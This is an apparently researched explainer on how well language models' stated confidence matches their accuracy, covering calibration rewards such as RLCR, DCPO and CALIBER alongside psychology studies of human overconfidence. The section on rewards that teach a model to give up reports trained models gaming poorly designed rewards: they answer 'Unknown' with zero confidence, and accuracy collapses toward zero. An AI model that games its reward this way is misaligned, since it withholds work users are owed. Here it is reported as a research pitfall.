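*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge in many fields, measures this directly. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declined questions count as zero. This is the same as OpenAI's proposed penalty with a threshold of 50%, so guessing pays only when an answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The test also reports a hallucination rate:

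$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{declined questions}}$$

Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13, and answered 54% of the questions correctly. This implies that it answered about 41% incorrectly and declined about 5%, a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 1 and answered about 40% correctly, which implies that it answered about 39% incorrectly and declined about 21%, a rate of roughly 65%. Gemini 3 Pro got more questions right than Grok 4, but on the questions it didn't get right, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

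These scores can't be compared directly with the latest ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy. Most models now score lower because the remaining questions are harder.

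## Training a model to report its confidence accurately

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a correct answer the same reward whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does not keep confidence in line with accuracy. Developers can change this by making the reward depend on stated confidence as well as correctness. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence only after training and does not change how the answers rank by confidence, whereas a reward could also teach the model to state lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

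### A reward for accurate confidence

The best-known method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for that one answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

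Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward is

$$0.6\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - 0.4q^2 = 0.36 - (q-0.6)^2$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence. Its average reward is highest, at 0.36, when it states 60% confidence. Stating 80% would average 0.32, and stating 100% would average 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 in all three cases.

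More generally, an answer with probability p of being right can earn an average reward of at most p². That maximum rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward is highest, on average, when the model gives that answer and reports its confidence accurately.

The RLCR reward is closely related to OpenAI's proposed penalty for wrong answers, which depends on a confidence threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved that averaging this penalty over many thresholds gives a reward that is highest when the model reports its confidence accurately. Giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the RLCR reward.

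Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on.

| | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
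| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The HotpotQA results show that more training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. If the base model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 93%. After RLCR, average confidence was at most about 65%, even though accuracy rose by 22 points. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and ordinary RLVR reached almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), but ECE was 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for RLVR.

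According to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, ordinary reinforcement learning "actively degraded" calibration. That is true of six of the seven datasets, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose while accuracy hardly changed. On the seventh, HotpotQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose so much.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra analysis. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. But the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers.

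### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake. Without the correctness term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

If the reward keeps the correctness term but doubles the weight of the squared error, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On a modified version of HotpotQA, accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% under an ordinary reward. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled weight reduced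 accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another. With the single weight that RLCR uses, accuracy stayed within about two points of its level under the ordinary reward at every level of difficulty.

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic score instead of a squared one. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the model's stated confidence approaches 100%. If developers add this score to a correctness reward of 1, answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 65%, so an answer with a 60% chance would no longer be worth giving. One way to avoid this is to train the model's reasoning first and then train only its confidence.

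### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward for accuracy conflicts with any attempt to lower confidence. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), therefore trains different parts of a reply with different rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the advantage for the tokens before the marker, and the accuracy of the stated confidence determines the advantage for those after it. Each reward directly changes the probabilities of only its own part's tokens, although both update the same network.

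GRPO already samples several answers to each question, and DCPO uses their success rate as part of the target for confidence. The success rate varies less by chance than the result of a single answer. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single result, scored as 0 or 1, and 0.17 for the success rate over eight answers. But the success rate is the same for every answer in the group, so on its own it can't train the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ma and colleagues therefore combine it with each answer's own result. With equal weights and six of eight answers right, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

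They averaged the results for Qwen3-8B over five mathematics tests:

| | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The GRPO model was right 60.4% of the time when it wasn't asked to state its confidence, so DCPO matched the best accuracy of ordinary training while removing about 70% of the original calibration error. Separating the rewards seems to matter, because accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258 when the researchers combined them. But RLCR also uses a combined reward, and its ECE was only 0.139, so the form of the penalty must matter too.

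DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, so accurate confidence doesn't always get the highest reward. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question are right and the model can't tell which. With equal weights, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 60% misses the target by 0.24 on average, but stating 80% misses it by only 0.20, so overconfidence gets a higher reward. With a squared penalty, stating 60% would get the highest reward. Tan and colleagues also point out that DCPO's reward does not necessarily lead to calibration. Ma and colleagues' own proof of calibration assumes a proper loss, which the absolute difference is not.

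### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a model for its confidence before and after it reasons, with a different training target each time. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, so the target is its success rate across a group of attempts at that question. After reasoning, it can estimate whether the answer it has written is right, so the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

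The researchers work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models, and they used two models based on Cohere's designs. They compared several methods using the same data and training algorithm. The version of DCPO in the table keeps its mixed target but not its separate treatment of tokens. Confidence is the number the model states after reasoning. The researchers tested the models on mathematics problems similar to the training data.

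| | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO target | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The second confidence score clearly helped the smaller model, but on these problems it made little difference to the larger one. The researchers used the same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the models did.

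CALIBER's advantage was clearer on graduate-level science questions, where the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. Swapping CALIBER's two targets raised its ECE to 0.143, which supports the idea that each target suits a particular point in the reply. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the larger model was right only about 5% of the time. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99% after ordinary RLVR and 45% after CALIBER, a large improvement but still 40 points above its accuracy.

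### Models that try only a few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating low confidence only if the model sometimes does so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that before such training, three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B) stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Even their wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high numbers.

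The paper proves that the training signal for each confidence level is proportional to how often the model gives that level. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but gives its confidence as 95% in 98 of 100 replies and as 60% in the other two. Answering 60% gets a higher reward on average, but training pushes the model towards it about 13 times more weakly than if the model gave the two levels equally often.

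When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell, but the model kept reporting mostly the same few confidence values, and AUROC did not improve during the run. The model could lower its average confidence without getting better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over eight mathematics tests, however, AUROC was higher after RLCR (0.824) than for the untrained model (0.719).

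The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, they selected equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learned to state its confidence from all the selected examples, but learned reasoning only from those with correct answers.

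With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. Its AUROC rose to 0.863 on the mathematics tests and 0.713 on the other questions. Four other methods also improved. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also lowered ECE, but it reduced AUROC on the other questions from 0.657 to 0.612, so the two stages have different effects.

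### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues say that methods such as RLCR improve calibration at the expense of accuracy, while Damani and colleagues proved that their reward has no such conflict. Four studies compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same models:

| | Test | Ordinary | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
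| Ma and colleagues | Five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Graduate-level science | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Graduate-level science | 59.9% | 42.8% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The first row is the original result, and the other three studies are independent of it. Most of the differences are small. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, about three-quarters of the 3.9-point loss came from two competitions with 30 problems each, and the gap shrinks to 0.9 points if the GRPO model also has to state its confidence. The 17-point drop in science is much larger, but the same model scored between 55.7% and 61.4% with four other calibration rewards, so calibration training does not necessarily cause such a drop.

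The proof describes the best possible result, and training may not reach it. Under RLCR, a right answer stated at confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under an ordinary reward, so the model may have less incentive to improve on hard questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can offset the smaller difference, so the weaker incentive is only a possible cause of the losses.

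Some methods don't use stated confidence. Wang and colleagues changed GRPO so that a right answer gets more credit when wrong answers to the same question have higher token confidence. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this improved AUROC by up to 15% and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. *RL-ARC* (2026), which rewards confidence in both the reasoning and the answer, aims only to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". The evidence suggests that calibration training usually causes little loss of accuracy on tasks like those in training, but its effect on accuracy in other tasks is less predictable.

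Public evidence does not establish whether the developers of frontier models use such rewards. Cohere, a commercial developer, has tested them, but its experiments do not show that it uses them in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gap between confidence and accuracy on some tests is consistent with this kind of training, but it could have other causes.

### Errors that a model repeats consistently

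A model can be well calibrated on average without being able to recognise its own mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten small open models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option.

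Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the models had not trained on. Part of the gain may come from a change in method, because the researchers read the trained prediction from the network's internal activity instead of asking the models for a number.

They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the models' answers, meaning how strongly the probabilities favoured one option, whether or not it was right. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science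 or medicine, the predictions again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned early in training to detect how settled their own answers were, and that this skill carried over to new subjects. In their account, the models later learned how often they were right on particular kinds of question, which helped only with similar questions.

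A model that has learned a myth from its training text may give it a probability of 97%, just as it would a well-known fact, so the probability can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose the model gives its answers to 100 familiar questions probabilities this high, and 90 are right. Stating 90% confidence in each answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which ten are wrong. If only 60 of 100 answers with equally high probabilities are right in an unfamiliar field, the model will still state 90% and be 30 points overconfident.

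In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models without special confidence training the same 100 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer. Yet stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among the samples did. The two models' AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that agreement among a few samples misses, although 17 errors are too few to show how often.

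The experiments by Yax and colleagues were also limited to small models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning might have exposed some of the errors, but it can't correct a fact that the model has learned wrongly and has no way to check. That correction has to come from outside the model, for example from a reliable document or feedback on similar questions.

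## Whether human experts grow overconfident as they learn

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied whether knowledge makes people overconfident. Some kinds of learning raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy, while others produce experts whose confidence almost exactly matches their accuracy.

### More information about one case

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes one of the earliest experiments, by Stuart Oskamp in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates read a four-part case study of Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about him and gave their confidence in each answer. Every question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

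| | After part 1 | After part 2 | After part 3 | After part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.0% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Average confidence | 33.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 52.8% |

The overconfidence gap grew from 7 points to 25, and the readers changed fewer of their answers after each new part. But accuracy was never far above chance, so the case study may have contained little that helped answer the questions. The experiment shows that confidence can grow when extra information is nearly useless and readers don't realise it.

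Paul Slovic and Bernard Corrigan found a similar pattern among eight experienced horse-race handicappers in the early 1970s. Each handicapper chose the facts he considered most useful, then predicted the results of 40 races with 5, 10, 20 and 40 of those facts. With more facts, all eight became steadily more confident, but their average accuracy stayed the same. Three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three didn't change.

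*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three later studies in which extra information also raised confidence more than accuracy. In one, experts in college football predicted games, according to The Health Care Blog's *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to combine many facts. If someone can use only the first six facts well, the next 24 add little to accuracy but still feel like evidence.

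Extra information can also make judgments worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), which Collins describes in *Additional information*, people predicted basketball results less accurately when they saw the teams' names as well as their statistics. In a betting experiment from the same research, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped them.

By contrast, more information reduced overconfidence in an experiment published in 1986. People estimated a set of similar quantities and gave ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, but with more information people widened them and made better estimates. More information therefore doesn't always make people overconfident, particularly when it is useful for the task.

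### A little practice

In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning studied how confidence changes as people learn a new skill. In four of their six studies, participants learned to make judgments from several unreliable clues. One task was to diagnose fictional "zombie diseases" from symptoms. According to Duke's *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*, participants were right 55% of the time at the start but estimated their accuracy at 50%, so they were slightly underconfident.

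After only a few cases, participants' confidence rose well above their accuracy, a pattern Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". They traced it to theories, many of them wrong, that participants had formed from those first cases. Later cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved. Then confidence began to rise again. Participants learned the correct diagnosis after each case, so prompt feedback alone didn't prevent the bubble.

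The other two studies used surveys of financial knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply in young adulthood, levelled off and rose again late in life, while their actual knowledge increased more slowly and steadily. These surveys compared people of different ages, so they are weaker evidence about how one person's confidence develops.

Joana Gonçalves de Sá and colleagues found a related pattern in four large surveys of scientific knowledge in the United States and Europe that together spanned 30 years. People with a fair amount of knowledge were the most overconfident, according to Nautilus' *a little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing*. The researchers inferred overconfidence from how often people gave a wrong answer instead of "don't know". This measure is similar to the hallucination rate that *AA-Omniscience* reports for language models.

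### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning used invented terms to test whether people recognize what they don't know. In one of their 2015 experiments, people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 specific terms, three of which were made up, including "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.

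Another experiment tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes these claims. Some participants took an easy geography quiz that made them feel expert, and then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist. The British Psychological Society concludes from the research that merely feeling like an expert can make people claim knowledge they don't have.

Education can have this effect too. In a talk published in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning described students who had just finished a course on psychology and law. When researchers asked them about made-up legal concepts, 83% claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class. Some of the effect remained two years later.

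However, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) separated what people knew from what they thought they knew. It found that people with more real knowledge were less likely to claim false knowledge, while people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. A course can increase both students' knowledge and their belief that they are experts, so whether they claim more or less false knowledge depends on which effect is larger.

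Experts can also be better calibrated overall without being less confident in their mistakes. Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the experts were less overconfident on average. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. Some language models likewise have a smaller overconfidence gap but are no less confident in their wrong answers.

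### Experts whose confidence matches their accuracy

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. Forecasters in the United States have given numerical probabilities of rain since the 1960s. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that these probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. For example, it rained on about 30% of the occasions when forecasters had said 30%. Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players were similarly well calibrated, although amateurs were overconfident.

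*Overconfidence over the lifespan* attributes such results to extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback, which most people rarely get. Without such feedback, experience can increase confidence without improving accuracy.

Philip Tetlock found both overconfidence and good calibration in his research on political forecasting. In a study that began in the 1980s, 284 experts predicted political and economic events, and many were badly overconfident. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock helped lead a team in forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, could update them as news arrived, and received Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Less than an hour of training in probability improved their accuracy and calibration, and the best, known as superforecasters, were well calibrated.

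Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, set out in 2009 when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They agreed on two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough for available clues to predict what will happen.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those regularities, with quick and clear feedback.

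A firefighter judging how a fire will spread can meet both conditions, but someone picking shares or predicting politics decades ahead can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence isn't evidence that the conditions are met, since people can feel just as sure of intuitions formed without them.

These conditions concern whether a judgment is likely to be right, but good calibration requires less. If nobody can predict which of two teams will win, a forecaster who gives each team 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Scoring people's forecasts can therefore teach them to moderate their confidence even where the environment keeps them from becoming much more accurate.

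Feedback doesn't always reduce overconfidence. Sieck (2005) found that a more intensive form of calibration feedback reduced it, but telling people the right answers or showing them ordinary calibration results didn't. Baranski and Petrusic gave people feedback after each of a series of difficult visual comparisons. The participants' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but their calibration didn't improve.

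Expertise can also leave calibration unchanged because confidence and accuracy rise together. Experts asked for a range usually place it closer to the true value than novices do, but they also make it narrower. Suppose a novice is typically off by 20 units and gives ranges 20 units wide, while an expert's errors and ranges are half that size. The two will miss the true value about equally often, although the expert's estimates are much more useful.

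### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves the most. In the original 1999 study, people in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Low performers are still less confident than high performers, as Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* points out, though popular accounts of the effect often claim that beginners are more confident than experts.

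Critics accept that low performers overestimate themselves but dispute that this is because they lack the skill to recognise their own mistakes. According to Silicon Canals, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that two general tendencies could produce much of the pattern. Most people rate themselves above average, and when two measures are imperfectly related, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other, which is called regression towards the mean.

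Suppose that everyone estimates their own percentile with the same rule:

$$\text{estimated percentile} = 55 + 0.2 \times \text{actual percentile}$$

People in the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would place themselves at 57.5, which is 45 points too high. People in the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, would place themselves at 72.5, which is 15 points too low. This looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though everyone's estimate depends equally weakly on their real ability.

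Dunning replies that other researchers have studied the pattern using established corrections for such statistical effects. Whichever side is right about the cause, the original design compares people with different levels of skill at one time, so it can't show how confidence changes as someone learns. The experiments with beginners are better evidence of that.

The same arithmetic helps explain the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% as questions get harder but confidence falls only from 80% to 65%, a person goes from 10 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident.

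### People and models on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave the same five tasks to online volunteers, who were not experts, and to chatbots available between late 2023 and early 2025. On American football, 502 volunteers predicted 60.6% of results correctly and estimated that they had got 58.7% right. ChatGPT was also well calibrated, getting 66.4% right and estimating 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. The chatbots answered only once a week, so their figures are less certain.

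In three of the tasks, participants estimated their total score before and after the main round. They received no feedback in between, so any improvement had to come from answering. The table shows the average results for 22 trivia questions, each with two possible answers.

| | Correct answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
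| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations after a task. That was true when participants had to recognise 20 rough sketches, but not when they played a trivia game. In the sketch task, people's average error in estimating their own score fell from 2.95 sketches before the task to 2.36 afterwards, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch on average but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. In the trivia game, the estimates of both Claude models got more accurate, while people's didn't.

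Some models' confidence was also a better guide than people's to which individual trivia answers were right. People's confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all (an AUROC of 0.50), while Sonnet's did so moderately well (0.65). On questions that nobody could look up, about one university's sports teams, courses and bookshop prices, people and models all scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Neither people nor models were consistently better across the five tasks.

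*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the hard–easy effect in eleven models. The models were generally underconfident on two easy sets of questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. Overall, their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Because the question sets differ in more than difficulty, the researchers built a test in which they could change difficulty alone.

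Each model predicted the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. It also gave the probability that its prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. The researchers compared these probabilities with the true ones from US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34.2% probability of being within 1 year, while the true probability was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

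Most of the effect came from the six models without special reasoning training. When the best achievable probability fell by 10 points, their overconfidence rose by about 7 points, compared with less than 2 points for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, so they were almost perfectly calibrated overall. The two groups also differed in size and age. A model may be able to work out these probabilities from life tables it saw in training, so the result may not extend to questions about obscure facts.

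Other studies disagree about how closely models resemble people. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that three older models were less sensitive to difficulty than people. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* describes research in which larger models showed the hard–easy effect, while smaller ones were overconfident at every level of difficulty. It also describes an "inverted Dunning-Kruger pattern", in which models' confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy. The hard–easy effect arises in people because their confidence also falls more slowly than their accuracy, so the pattern may be less distinctive than its name suggests.

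Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the life-expectancy test, has two more comparisons of people and models under way. In the first, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), people and models give a full range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the second, described in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, they guess how other people answered survey questions. Neither study had published results by early December 2026.

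### How far the parallel with training goes

Reading more about one case resembles a model reasoning for longer, since both can raise confidence without changing the answer. Oskamp's result most resembles the SimpleQA result, where more reasoning effort raised models' calibration error much more than their accuracy. But Oskamp's readers received new facts, while a model reasoning without tools has only what it already knows. In some experiments, longer reasoning also improved both accuracy and calibration. A test closer to Oskamp's would give a model a case file in stages and record its accuracy and confidence after each stage.

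Human practice resembles model training less closely, because confidence rises at different times. Beginners become overconfident after a few cases, when they have a theory but little skill. Classifiers trained repeatedly on the same examples become most overconfident late, after their accuracy has levelled off. But both can fit a small set of examples too closely and apply the same pattern to new cases.

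The closest match is between scored forecasts and training with a proper loss. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, and RLCR uses the same squared penalty to train language models. Forecasters also can't have memorised each new day's weather, just as most pretraining text is new to the model, so both settings soon penalise excess confidence.

Good calibration may not carry over to new tasks for either AI models or human experts. RLCR calibrated a model much better on questions like those in training than on unfamiliar ones. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others, and who may not notice when they move between them.

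Preference training resembles a job that rewards people for sounding sure. Tetlock found that the political experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their colleagues. A reward model that scores confident replies higher can likewise raise a language model's stated confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

People may exaggerate to protect a reputation or a career, but a model has neither, so explanations of human overconfidence based on status or self-esteem don't apply to it directly. This difference matters less if Dunning is right that human overconfidence comes mainly from how people think rather than from ego. He argues that people readily produce a plausible answer, as a chatbot does, and then trust it. In samples of Americans, people were about 80% sure they knew in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun, but only 15% correctly chose winter.

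Confidence is also easier to examine in a model than in people. NASA's official estimate of the risk of a space shuttle accident was equivalent to one accident in 300 years of daily launches. Outsiders can't easily determine whether NASA believed this or only needed to appear confident, a question raised in the textbook that describes Oskamp's study. With an open model, researchers can compare its stated confidence with its token probabilities and with its repeated answers to the same question.

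These measures can disagree, so a comparison with people depends on which one researchers choose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that people and models look similarly overconfident when judged only by their stated confidence, but that part of the models' problem may be that they fail to communicate uncertainty. Models' stated confidence also changed when Xu and colleagues asked them to answer as an expert or as a layperson, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

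## When to rely on a confident advanced system

Suppose an older and a newer AI system answer the same 1,000 questions, and reviewers check every answer except those the system is highly confident in. The older system gets 300 wrong and is highly confident in 40% of those, so 120 errors go unchecked and reviewers see the other 180. The newer one gets 100 wrong and is highly confident in 90% of those, so 90 errors go unchecked and reviewers see only 10.

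Fewer errors get through with the newer system, but its confidence now does little to help reviewers find them. If the older system is highly confident in 80% of its right answers, reviewers check 320 answers, and more than half of those are wrong. If the newer system is highly confident in 95% of its right answers, they check 55, and fewer than one in five is wrong. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, falls from 0.70 to 0.525, close to chance.

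### Routine and high-stakes use

Reviewers can catch more errors by also checking a random selection of the highly confident answers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 answers they would have to check, on average, to leave a given number of errors. It assumes that they recognise every error they see.

| Errors left | Checks, older system | Checks, newer system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 490 | 55 |
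| 50 | 717 | 475 |
| 10 | 943 | 895 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In routine work that can tolerate 90 errors, the newer system saves reviewers almost nine-tenths of the effort. In high-stakes work that can tolerate only 10, reviewers must check about nine in ten answers with either system. The newer system is still the better choice because it makes a third as many errors, but its confidence doesn't justify skipping the checks.

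The costs determine how sure a user needs to be. Suppose a check costs K, an undetected error costs L, and an answer has a probability p of being right. Skipping the check makes sense only if the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is less than K, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{K}{L}$$

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $50, skipping the check is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. If an error costs $50,000, that chance must be above 99.99%. These thresholds apply to the real chance that the answer is right, which may differ from the confidence the system states. The newer system's highly confident answers are right 90.5% of the time, which is just enough for the first case and far too low for the second.

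### How people respond to confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78), but people's estimates did so less well (0.59 to 0.60). On multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

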